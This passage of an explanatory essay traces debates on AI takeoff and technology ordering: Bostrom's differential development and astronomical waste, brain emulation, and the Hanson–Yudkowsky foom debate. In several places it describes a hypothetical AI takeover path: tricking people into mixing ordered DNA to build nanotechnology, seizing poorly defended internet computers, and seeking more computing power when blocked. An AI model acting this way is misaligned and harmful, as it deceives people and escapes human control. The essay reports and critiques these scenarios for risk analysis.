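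In biotechnology, he wanted more research on vaccines, antiviral and antibacterial drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and he wanted biological weapons delayed as long as possible. He also gave an example that shows how hard it can be to tell from a proposal whether research will lead to something dangerous. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. They quickly published their work, and scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier.

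### Why superintelligence should come early

In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies he thought especially worth promoting because they could reduce many risks at once. It could advise people on policy, and it could speed up nanotechnology so much that defences would follow soon after the first dangerous replicators. Nanotechnology, though, would do little to make superintelligence safer. He admitted that superintelligence had its own dangers, but thought people would have to face them at some point anyway.

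As an invented example, suppose that nanotechnology carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if it arrives first, that superintelligence carries a 30% risk whenever it arrives, and that a superintelligence that goes well eliminates the nanotechnology risk.

| Order | Chance of surviving nanotechnology | Chance of surviving superintelligence | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence first | 100% | 70% | 30% |
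| Nanotechnology first | 80% | 70% | 44% |

If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both technologies, and its chance of doing so is only 56% (80% of 70%). Delaying superintelligence might still be better if people used the extra time to make it safer. To match the 70% chance of survival in the other order, they would need an 87.5% chance of surviving superintelligence, since 80% of 87.5% is 70%. The delay therefore improves the odds only if it cuts the superintelligence risk from 30% to below 12.5%.

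This case for hurrying depends heavily on the numbers. If nanotechnology carries a risk of only 5%, delaying superintelligence lowers the total risk as long as it brings the superintelligence risk below about 26%. If nanotechnology is so far off that superintelligence will come first even after the delay, any reduction in the superintelligence risk is an improvement. Once the nanotechnology risk reaches 30%, no amount of extra safety makes up for it. The example also assumes that a good superintelligence removes the whole nanotechnology risk. If it removes only half, the total risk with superintelligence first rises to 37%, and the delay lowers the total risk if it brings the superintelligence risk below about 21%.

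### Would everything arrive eventually?

The example also assumes that somebody will eventually build superintelligence. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) called the general form of this assumption the "technological completion conjecture": if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He used the conjecture again in *Superintelligence* five years later.

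He compared research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour determines where the piles grow first, but if you keep pouring, the sand eventually fills the whole box. A field that nobody funds may still advance as better instruments and a better understanding of nature make its problems easy enough to solve with very little effort.

The conjecture would be false if some capability were physically possible but too difficult for any amount of work to achieve, or if people could develop a technology but never did, even though research continued elsewhere. The conjecture doesn't apply if research stops altogether, for instance because civilisation collapses or a world government suppresses it.

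The 2002 argument needs something like this conjecture, because without it, delay might mean that people never face the danger. Suppose, in the example above, that after nanotechnology there is only a 50% chance that anyone ever builds superintelligence. The total risk of developing nanotechnology first then falls from 44% to 32%. If that chance is below about 42%, developing nanotechnology first is safer, even though superintelligence is as dangerous as before.

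Bostrom had a possible answer to this, since he counted the failure to develop advanced technology as one kind of existential disaster. If humanity needs superintelligence to reach its potential, then never building it would be such a disaster. But that is a claim about what makes a future good, and someone content with a long human future without superintelligence has no reason to accept it.

The conjecture is also too weak to support the argument about order. It doesn't specify when a technology will arrive, and "eventually" might mean a thousand years. Paper lanterns were rising on hot air many centuries before anyone flew in a balloon, in 1783, so people can leave a feasible invention undeveloped for a very long time. Bostrom also pointed out that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it in any particular way, or at all. To know that people must face a danger in this century, we would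 need to know much more about who wants the technology and how hard it is to develop.

### Safety before speed

Bostrom judged it misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He therefore proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. The rule suits decisions about the order of technologies well, because the best order is then the one with the highest chance of getting through the whole sequence, even if another order could lead to a better outcome.

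Bostrom distinguished maxipok from "maximin", the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, so the worst case of every action includes extinction. Maximin therefore favours whatever is most enjoyable on the assumption that everyone is about to die, and Bostrom remarked that under this rule we should all start partying. He didn't treat maxipok as an absolute principle, since morality has other aims besides preventing the end of the world.

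*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how much speed matters by comparison. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. The paper uses existing estimates that a very advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷ per second or fewer. That is enough computing power for about 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10³⁸ potential lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. Even with only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss is more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

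Bostrom argued that a utilitarian, who wants to bring about as much wellbeing as possible, should prioritize reducing existential risk over developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while we can change when we settle them by years or decades. If the resources will last a billion years, a ten-year delay loses about one part in a hundred million of their value, but extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

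That figure depends on giving people who might never exist the same weight as people who do. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction would be bad because it would shorten about six billion lives by an average of perhaps forty years, which is terrible but, he thought, comparable to poverty and disease. People with this view also have a reason to want faster progress, since advanced technology might come soon enough to save them from ageing. They have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against that of dying in a catastrophe.

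The person-affecting case for speed weakens as much longer lives become more likely. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online group reading Bostrom's 2014 book, points out that if society already has a reasonable chance of greatly extending people's lives, those people have far more to lose in a catastrophe. They should then be more careful about trading safety for speed.

Later writers have mostly kept the conclusion of Bostrom's 2003 paper but changed the meaning of its title. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" for what is lost if humanity spreads into space late. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, later writers typically use it for what would be lost if humanity never spread into space, or did so badly.

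Putting safety first can mean developing a technology sooner. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come early in the sequence of technologies because he thought that order was safer. Waiting ten years is worth it only if the delay reduces the eventual risk by more than the risk humanity faces in the meantime.

### Waiting risks and crossing risks

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explicitly separated these two dangers. A "state risk" lasts as long as some condition lasts. For example, each year that the world has large nuclear arsenals brings another chance of nuclear war. A "step risk" comes with a transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and ends when the transition is over. Hurrying reduces a state risk because people spend less time exposed to it, but it doesn't generally reduce a step risk and may increase it if people prepare less carefully.

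Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the world runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year until superintelligence arrives, and that superintelligence then carries a one-off risk of 30%. Waiting fifty years adds a state risk of nearly 5%. If people use that time to reduce the step risk to 25%, the total risk is 28.7%, slightly lower than the 30% from going ahead at once. But if the annual risk is 0.2%, the total is 32.1%, so waiting increases the risk.

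By 2014 Bostrom considered the state risks of a world without superintelligence low compared with the step risk of creating it, and this changed some of his advice. In 2002 he had recommended pursuing information technology as vigorously as possible. Now he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably undesirable overall, at least for someone who cares more about humanity's long-term future than about the people alive today.

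*Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's reasons. Faster hardware would probably bring machine intelligence sooner, leaving less time to learn how to control it. Programmers could also use more computing power to make up for a poor understanding of intelligence, and a machine that its builders don't understand is probably more dangerous. There might also be much more computing power available than the first such machine needs (a "hardware overhang"), and the machine could use the rest to improve very quickly. Finally, cheap hardware would give small projects a better chance, and he expected them to be less careful about safety.

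He saw one possible advantage in the overhang, which is that a faster takeoff makes a singleton more likely, and a singleton could prevent later conflicts. A faster takeoff would also leave less time to respond if the machine had the wrong goals, so whether this is an advantage depends on how confident the builders are that they have given it the right ones.

Hardware had also been useful in other ways, for instance by making possible the internet, where people could discuss the dangers of AI. Bostrom thought existing computers were good enough for much of this. The reading-group notes object that people in the nineteenth century could have said the same about their machines. If past progress brought benefits nobody predicted, it's hard to be sure that existing hardware is enough.

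The notes record Kenzi Amodei's objection to the judgement that waiting is fairly safe. We can detect about 10²² stars but see no sign that anyone has settled space. Something must usually prevent life from getting that far, an obstacle known as the "Great Filter". If it is still ahead of us, it is more likely to be something that happens before superintelligence than a hostile superintelligence that spreads through the universe, because we would be able to see the ones that other civilisations had made. The state risks may therefore be much higher than Bostrom thought.

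This argument has two weak points. First, the filter may be behind us, for example if the first cells or the first complex organisms were extraordinarily unlikely to appear. Second, as a reader replied to Amodei, an AI could destroy its makers without then settling the universe. Neither possibility shows that waiting is safe, but both make it hard to get a useful number from the lack of any sign of alien civilizations.

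### Should uploads come first?

In 2002, Bostrom allowed one main exception to the rule that superintelligence should precede nanotechnology. It might be important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds instead of building artificial ones, and nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

*The Future of Humanity* describes how uploading might work. Machines would slice preserved brain tissue and scan the slices with powerful microscopes. Software would reconstruct the network of neurons from the images and combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. A large computer would then run the result. With very detailed scans and plenty of computing power, uploading might not require much understanding of how the brain produces thought. Bostrom expected that uploads might think thousands or millions of times faster than people.

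Uploading is attractive because an upload would start with a human's values. But human values aren't always kind, and Bostrom's list of disasters includes an egoistical upload that might use its lead to stop anyone else from uploading.

In 2014 Bostrom examined the idea more thoroughly, now usually under the name "brain emulation". He considered three possible advantages, and none was clear-cut:

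- **We understand how humans behave.** But we know much less about how an altered emulation would behave, and programmers could design an AI so that it was easier to understand.
- **Emulations would inherit human values.** But an emulation good enough to do profitable work might still be too inaccurate to preserve the person's values.
- **The takeoff might be slower.** This could give people more time to keep control, but it would also make a multipolar outcome more likely, and it isn't certain that the takeoff would be slower at all.

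Research on brain emulation might also lead to "neuromorphic" AI, if scientists used what they learned about the brain to build systems that resembled it in some ways without copying anyone's mind. Bostrom thought this would probably be bad. Funding brain emulation to avoid dangerous AI might therefore bring dangerous AI closer.

A successful emulation project might only postpone the problem, because someone could still build an artificial superintelligence afterwards. The emulations might handle that second transition better than we would, since they would think faster and be closer to the AI in ability, but humanity would have to survive both transitions. If emulation carried a 10% risk, to use invented numbers again, it would have to reduce the later AI risk from 30% to about 22% just to keep the total risk at 30%. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably make the first transition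 safer, but that its effect on the total risk was unclear.

### Objections to choosing the order

Many of the technologies Bostrom wanted to promote also have harmful uses. He conceded in a note that intelligence enhancement would make evil people better at getting what they want, and that dictators could use surveillance, but he thought both were worth promoting on balance. For surveillance, he favoured the writer David Brin's idea of two-way transparency, in which the public can also watch the agencies that watch it. This would help where citizens can act on what they see, but would do little under a repressive world government, which good surveillance would make easier to maintain.

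Choosing the right order may also require more foresight than anyone has, as mistaken early forecasts of nanotechnology suggest. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who wrote about the social effects of nanotechnology, called predictability irrelevant and recommended learning from experience and building institutions that can adapt. Bostrom replied that these methods involve prediction too. Past experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply, and you can't tell which institutions will adapt well without some idea of what they'll have to adapt to.

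He was right that people can't avoid making predictions, but some policies depend on them much less than others. Better vaccines and diagnostics are useful against natural epidemics even if nobody ever releases an engineered virus. Building a superintelligence early, by contrast, is useful only if several uncertain predictions are correct, and it can't be undone if they are wrong.

Bostrom admitted that how much "we" can influence technology depends on who "we" are. He considered research that advances attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, but beneficial if done by a country "we identify as responsible", because it increases that country's lead. Almost every government regards itself as responsible. If rival governments all followed this advice, each would speed up the same research to stay ahead of the others, causing the arms race the policy was supposed to prevent.

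Individual donors and researchers may have so little influence that none of this matters. One possible reply is that the stakes described in *Astronomical Waste* are so large that even a tiny change in the probability of extinction outweighs almost everything else. Bostrom also thought that small sums have the most effect in neglected fields. He estimated that a million dollars would greatly increase the amount of research on existential risk but would make little difference if spent on world peace. But a tiny influence in the wrong direction matters just as much, so the size of the stakes gives no guidance to someone who can't tell whether faster hardware helps or harms.

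### Later versions

In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett and colleagues turned the idea into a more general principle for governments and research funders. They distinguished safety technologies, which make a risky technology itself less dangerous, from defensive ones, which limit the harm it does, and from substitutes, which offer similar benefits at lower risk. Wind and solar power are substitutes for coal. They are also good evidence that the order of technologies can be influenced, because governments subsidised them for decades while they were expensive and so helped make them cheap. But clean energy is an easy case, because people knew what coal did to the air long before they replaced it and had time to replace it gradually.

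Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", or "d/acc", in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He wanted faster progress on technologies that favour defence, such as better protection against airborne disease and more secure software. Unlike Bostrom, he was very wary of solutions that concentrate power, so he preferred defences that people can use without trusting a central authority. In a January 2025 follow-up, he accepted that defence might not be enough if superintelligence came very soon, and discussed a temporary worldwide cut in available computing power as a last resort.

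In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt applied the idea within AI, arguing for speeding up uses of AI that would help people deal with existential risks, such as tools for forecasting and for reaching agreements. In 2002 Bostrom had hoped to get good advice from a superintelligence, which meant accepting the danger of creating one first. Narrower tools might provide some of that advice before a superintelligence exists, but many of them will also have harmful uses. For example, a program that finds flaws in software protects people only if they repair the flaws before an attacker runs the same program.

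## Would one project pull far ahead of the rest of the world?

Yudkowsky's plan for a small team assumed that an AI able to improve itself would soon pull far ahead of everyone else. This assumption combines the claim that the takeoff would be fast, lasting perhaps weeks or hours, with the claim that it would be local, happening inside one project while the rest of the world stayed much as it was. Either could be true without the other. For example, if every company rented the same rapidly improving software, the takeoff would be fast but not local.

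Yudkowsky defended both claims between 2008 and 2013. Hanson thought machine intelligence might speed up the whole economy enormously but saw very little chance that a single project would take over the world.

### Fermi's atomic pile

People often doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion because AI research had been so slow. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky answered them with the example of the first nuclear reactor. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team was stacking layers of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago.

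When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. Each generation of neutrons is larger than the last if *k* is above 1, but if *k* is below 1, the generations shrink and the chain reaction dies out.

Fermi calculated that the pile's multiplication factor, *k*, would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. His team finished layer 57 on 1 December 1942, with rods in place to absorb neutrons and keep the reaction from starting. The next day they pulled out the last rod in steps. After each step the radiation rose and then levelled off, until Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the radiation would keep climbing. With *k* at only 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes he let the pile run,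 a rise of about 16,000 times.

Yudkowsky applied the same arithmetic to self-improvement. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, one breakthrough sets off a chain of about 1,700 improvements, counting the first, before it dies out. At 1.0006, the average chain grows without limit. Programmers might make slow, steady progress, as Fermi's team had when adding material, until one more small change caused a runaway.

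He also used the pile to argue that the pace of AI research is poor evidence of how fast a finished AI would improve. The pile took years to build, but once it was running, events in it happened on the timescale of nuclear reactions.

Even with *k* at 1.0006, Fermi could control the reaction only because some neutrons are released late. Every 100 fissions release 242 neutrons almost immediately and another 1.58 about ten seconds later on average. The late neutrons stretch the average time between generations to about a tenth of a second, so the number of neutrons takes 1,200 generations, or about two minutes, to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, a condition called "prompt critical", the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second.

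The comparison is useful for showing how a gradual cause can have a sudden effect, but it fails in several ways:

- A neutron late in the chain is as good at splitting atoms as an early one. Improvements to a program aren't interchangeable like this. An AI would probably find the easy ones first, so its *k* might start at 1.5 and fall below 1 after a few rounds. It would also become better at looking for improvements, which might keep *k* high.
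- Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate *k* in advance. Nobody could do this for an AI.
- Uranium doesn't react to obstacles. An AI that ran short of computing power might look for a way to get more, which makes it harder to control than a pile.
- The pile illustrates a fast process but not a local one. The Soviet Union started its own first reactor four years later.

In his chapter, Yudkowsky gave other reasons to expect a jump. A promising prototype might attract another $100 million, which could buy a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted that this would make the AI anything like a thousand times more intelligent, but he couldn't rule out a large gain. Even steady progress might look like a jump, because people think of a village idiot and Einstein as opposite ends of the scale of intelligence. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are almost at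 the same point, so a steadily improving AI could seem to go suddenly from stupid to brilliant. He didn't find that exact story plausible, though, because he expected self-improvement to be far from steady.

### A week to build nanotechnology

A more intelligent program would still need some way to affect the physical world. Yudkowsky argued that electronic circuits could in principle run a mind a million times faster than a brain. Such a mind would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds, so it would find human helpers very slow and look for faster tools.

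He described one way it might get them. The AI would work out how to design proteins that do particular jobs, then email DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order. It would pay someone to mix the vials that arrived, or trick them into doing it. It would then use the resulting crude molecular machines to build better ones until it had full nanotechnology. He guessed this might take about a week.

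This step is important for the claim that the takeoff would be local, because a project with its own nanotechnology would no longer need suppliers, customers or employees. It's also one of the weakest steps, because thinking a million times faster doesn't make chemicals react faster. If the first proteins didn't work, the AI would have to wait for another delivery, and it might need hundreds. Yudkowsky said he was only describing one path he could imagine, and that a mind with thousands of years to think would probably find a better one. Perhaps it would, but that possibility is more a reason for caution than evidence that a quick path exists.

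### What Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in November and December 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they shared. Their book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and some later material. "Foom" is their word for an AI suddenly becoming far more powerful by improving itself.

Near the start, Hanson listed the points they seemed to agree on. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented effects and risks. It would probably arrive within a century, although progress so far didn't strongly suggest it would arrive in the next few decades. Programmers might write it by hand or copy human brains. Long-term trends were suggestive but not strong evidence. Some people should already be working on how to make such machines friendly.

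Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed modestly about which method would succeed first. Hanson expected brain emulations in about two to six decades, while Yudkowsky favoured hand-written AI. They disagreed most about the chance that one hand-written AI would change "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

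Yudkowsky's argument went roughly like this:

1. The power of a mind, or of natural selection, is its ability to find rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones.
2. So far, the processes that do this have hardly ever improved themselves. Natural selection produced cats, but cats didn't redesign natural selection. People invented science, but they still have much the same brains as the first farmers.
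3. An AI that rewrites its own code would improve the process that does the improving.
4. This kind of feedback either fades out or runs away, so it probably wouldn't continue at a pace that suits people.
5. The first AI to run away wouldn't have to share its discoveries, and would need little from anyone else.

If all five are true, a project that started as a minor competitor could end up with no competitors. Hanson disputed nearly every step of the argument.

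### Recursion and the inventor of the mouse

Yudkowsky explained the third premise with an example in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the debate. Someone buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, but he spends the $500, so his income from it doesn't grow. If he reinvested the interest at the same rate, it would compound, and his yearly income from it would double about every 14 years. Yudkowsky thought most human progress was like spending the interest, because better tools and ideas don't give us better brains.

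Hanson had opened the debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools. It would keep the best ones secret until it was productive enough to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working, then described a real person who had come close to trying it.

Douglas Engelbart realised in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and shared editing. Engelbart was years ahead of nearly everyone and had a skilled team using its tools to build better ones, but the team never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights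 as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would compare a computer mouse to a self-improving AI. Engelbart's tools did not change the brains of the engineers who used them, and Yudkowsky guessed, trying to be generous, that the tools made people about 10% better at the work that leads to further tools.

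This is a good answer to the example, but he still has a problem with Eurisko, his favourite case of a program that improved itself, because it had also stopped improving. He explained this by saying that the curve is flat below some threshold and goes "foom" above it. That may be true, but then no failure so far can count much against him, since he can always say that the program was below the threshold. To be convincing, he needed some way to tell how far below the threshold a program was.

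### Apes and humans

The human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. Natural selection worked on our ancestors fairly steadily for millions of years, with no sudden change in the structure of their brains. Yet people went from caves to skyscrapers in a few tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky thought this showed that a modest, gradual change in a mind can have an enormous effect. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he guessed that one improvement had led to another. For example, getting better at modelling other members of the group may have made our ancestors better at modelling themselves.

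Chimpanzees couldn't copy any of this because one species can't borrow another's brain design, so our ancestors kept their whole lead. Yudkowsky's still more extreme example was the first molecule that copied itself, whose descendants now cover the Earth. There were no other self-copying molecules for it to exchange improvements with.

But the people who lived in caves had nearly the same brains as the people who built skyscrapers. They differed mainly in how much they knew, and people had learned it from each other. So the example also supports Hanson's view that progress depends on a large community. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that no amount of shared knowledge would help a chimpanzee build a skyscraper. An intelligent program would be better placed than the cave dwellers or the chimpanzee because it could read what humanity had already written down instead of spending thousands of years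 discovering it, though its human rivals could read the same books.

### Leaks, trade and accumulated knowledge

Hanson approached the question of locality by asking why the best firm in an industry is sometimes only slightly better than the others and sometimes far ahead. He listed fifteen factors. Three of them are especially important for AI:

- **Leaks.** The more competitors can learn about the best design, the more they copy it. Shared standards make copying easier.
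- **Trade.** If firms buy parts from each other, the winner's suppliers gain too.
- **The number of insights.** A firm can get far ahead if quality depends on a few crucial choices. This is much less likely if it depends on a great many small ones.

He thought these factors explained the historical record. One form of life seems to have eliminated every other, but no group displaced everyone else so completely through farming or industry, mainly because information leaked more easily. He expected this to continue.

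Yudkowsky accepted these factors but added others. Very different designs increase the variation among competitors and make shared standards less likely. AI projects with different goals for the future have less reason to cooperate than Engelbart had to share the mouse with fellow scientists. An AI might also seize most of the poorly defended computers on the internet, then defend them against later AIs.

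Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI would need to know. After Eurisko, Lenat spent many years on Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson admired it. He thought AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew too little, and that people overrated clever design. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. If Hanson was right, the first good AI would contain an enormous amount of knowledge from many sources, and a small team would struggle to collect it all. Yudkowsky's project could succeed only if most of an AI's value lay in a design that a few people could work out.

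Leaks only help rivals who have time to use them. Suppose everyone else can copy the leader's improvements after six months. If the leader's ability doubles every three years, it stays about 12% ahead. If its ability doubles every week, it is about 67 million times ahead by the time the others can copy its first improvement. So although "fast" and "local" are separate claims, a sufficiently fast takeoff would probably be local too. Bostrom later argued this using estimates of how far ahead projects usually are. It isn't certain, because the delay could also shrink, for example if a spy stole the program itself and so didn't need six months to understand it.

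### The record of earlier growth spurts

In his other main argument, Hanson counted four past switches to much faster growth: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From their timing and size, he estimated that another switch was likely within a century. The transition would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to month.

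Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting a gradual takeoff, like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people improve many technologies and each technology becomes a starting point for others. It would be gradual only in that no single invention would account for most of the progress. It would hardly be slow, since an economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year.

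Yudkowsky objected that these figures all come from a world in which engineers' thinking speed never changed. If engineers thought a million times faster, he expected progress to speed up, whatever trend had held before. He also thought a self-improving AI would be a much bigger change than farming, comparable only to the origin of life. Hanson replied that thousands of researchers had tested the concepts of growth economics on many different cases, while Yudkowsky was relying on concepts he had worked out for himself.

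Hanson then tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against the past. As he understood it, the largest increases in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with cells, sex, writing and science. He compared these predictions with five dramatic changes in the fossil record, from 3.8 billion to 600 million years ago. Perhaps two of them matched the predicted smaller increases, and none matched the largest. Humans, farming and industry also seem to have increased growth by similar amounts, although the theory implied that humans should have increased it by far the most. And writing can't have caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote didn't help much with crops.

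The test counts somewhat against Yudkowsky, but Hanson admitted that the fossil record is poor. Yudkowsky had also asked for a different graph, one that plotted improvement in designs against the effort put into improving them rather than against time. Nobody had a scale for measuring either effort or improvement. Hanson's series has only four events, and he put the chance that it would not continue roughly as before at 25% to 50%.

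He said that if the series broke down he would feel only "one or two bits of surprise", as much as when a coin lands heads once or twice in a row. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never thought of making quantitative predictions until Hanson suggested comparing his theory with growth rates. He named one result that would make him "downright indignant": a superintelligence that thought a million times faster than human engineers but made slower progress. Either test would have been hard to use to settle the argument beforehand, because both require waiting for the next great change.

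### Returns on reinvested intelligence

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to state the disagreement in a form that economists could work on. He asked how much better an AI gets at thinking each time it puts some of its effort into more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the question, in which the key issue is whether a given increase in intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design.

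Yudkowsky compared three possible answers, again using the language of the pile.

In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1. Each further gain takes exponentially more work, so if the AI does work *w*, it gains only log(*w*). If *w* is 1,000, the gain is 6.908 (using natural logs). Reinvesting that gain raises it to 6.915, and a third round makes almost no difference. In this world, people could build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would achieve only slightly more than one copy and might not be worth what they cost.

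In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. AI then adds to growth, but no single AI matters much compared with more than seven billion people. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, though Hanson hadn't confirmed that the account was fair.

In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 and the AI doesn't have to wait for slow steps such as building a chip factory. It could rewrite its software, or buy or steal access to more computers. By the time these quick gains ran out, it would be intelligent enough to make nanotechnology. Two AIs with the same returns could improve at very different speeds if one of them had to wait for new hardware, much as late neutrons slow the growth of a nuclear chain reaction.

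Yudkowsky's evidence for the third answer came largely from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as the step from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He argued that it should have taken much longer if each step in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last. He called this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. In *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, an outline of the paper, he also accepted that the problem almost certainly gets harder at different rates for evolution, human engineers and AI engineers. The evidence is a fair reply to the claim that intelligence must run into steep diminishing returns below the human level, but it's much weaker evidence about what happens above that level, because evolution hasn't produced anything smarter than humans.

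### A simple growth law

One equation covers all three kinds of growth:

dI/dt = c·Iᵏ

Here *I* is intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it is increasing, and *c* sets the overall speed. The exponent *k* measures how strongly the rate of improvement depends on the current level of intelligence. It is different from the pile's multiplication factor, although 1 is the dividing line for both.

If *k* is below 1, intelligence keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last. If *k* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If *k* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and intelligence in the equation becomes infinite in a finite time. A real machine would run into physical limits first, but it might be far beyond human intelligence by then.

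The table starts with *I* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, so that every version begins by growing at 10% a year.

| *k* | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 6.2 | 58 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 148 |
| 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 9.3 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Infinite since year 10 | Infinite since year 10 |

In the debate, Yudkowsky argued that a gentle takeoff needs exactly the right law of diminishing returns, an unlikely coincidence that he compared to flying through a keyhole. The equation partly supports him, since only *k* = 1 gives steady exponential growth forever. But with *k* at 0.9 or 1.1, growth looks almost exponential for the first decade, and at 1.1 the runaway takes 100 years. Over the next few decades, then, a gentle takeoff requires less of a coincidence than he suggested.

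A value of 1 or less doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff either. If *c* is a hundred times larger, everything in the table happens a hundred times sooner, and exponential growth doubles intelligence every 25 days, about as fast as Hanson expected the whole economy to grow.

Nobody in 2013 could measure *k*. There was no self-improving AI to observe, and the table shows that even ten years of good data might not distinguish 0.9 from 1.1. There was also no agreed unit of intelligence, and growth that is exponential on one scale is linear on a logarithmic version of that scale. *k* might also change as the machine improved, so a value measured below human level might be wrong above it.

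Yudkowsky recognised most of this. He wrote that we shouldn't expect to calculate as precisely as Fermi had, because we don't understand minds as well as Fermi understood uranium. He hoped each side would write down its curve and say which curves past events had already ruled out. This was a better way to argue than exchanging analogies, but he presented it as an open problem for research.

### Muehlhauser and Salamon's more cautious case

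Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued for a weaker claim in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They used "intelligence explosion" to mean only that a program improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. This might happen in several ways, and they didn't assume that each of the first AIs would be in one place.

This modest definition helped Muehlhauser and Salamon answer the computer scientist Drew McDermott. Most computer scientists believe that for some problems, checking an answer is quick but finding one takes impossibly long once the problem is large. Planning the best route through hundreds of cities is roughly such a problem. McDermott argued that if this belief is correct, no method of improvement can keep producing programs that quickly solve larger and larger versions of these problems. Muehlhauser and Salamon agreed that the belief was probably correct but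 denied that it made an explosion less plausible. People can't solve every such problem, and a program can be far more capable than people without solving them all either.

Their case is easier to accept than Yudkowsky's because it doesn't depend on a takeoff lasting days or on a machine that invents nanotechnology in a week. They would still be right if a program outperformed humans only after twenty years of improvement in a hundred competing companies. But a plan for a small team to build the first superintelligence, and so decide what happened next, depended on the stronger claim that the team would get far ahead and stay there.

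## A lone project, a coalition or everyone: races and cooperation

A plan to make AI safe also has to specify who will carry it out. In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky classified plans by how many people must cooperate. A "unanimous" strategy fails if even one person or small group refuses to cooperate. A "majoritarian" strategy needs most members of a large group, such as a country's voters or the world's governments, but can succeed despite a few holdouts. A "local" strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money to finish a particular task. Speeding up a technology usually takes a local strategy, slowing one down takes a majoritarian one, and stopping one altogether tends to require everybody.

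Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies, which require everyone to cooperate, impossible. Suppose fifty laboratories could build a dangerous AI, and each year each has a 99% chance of keeping a promise not to. The chance that all fifty keep it is about 61% for one year and less than 1% for ten. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs always turns up eventually.

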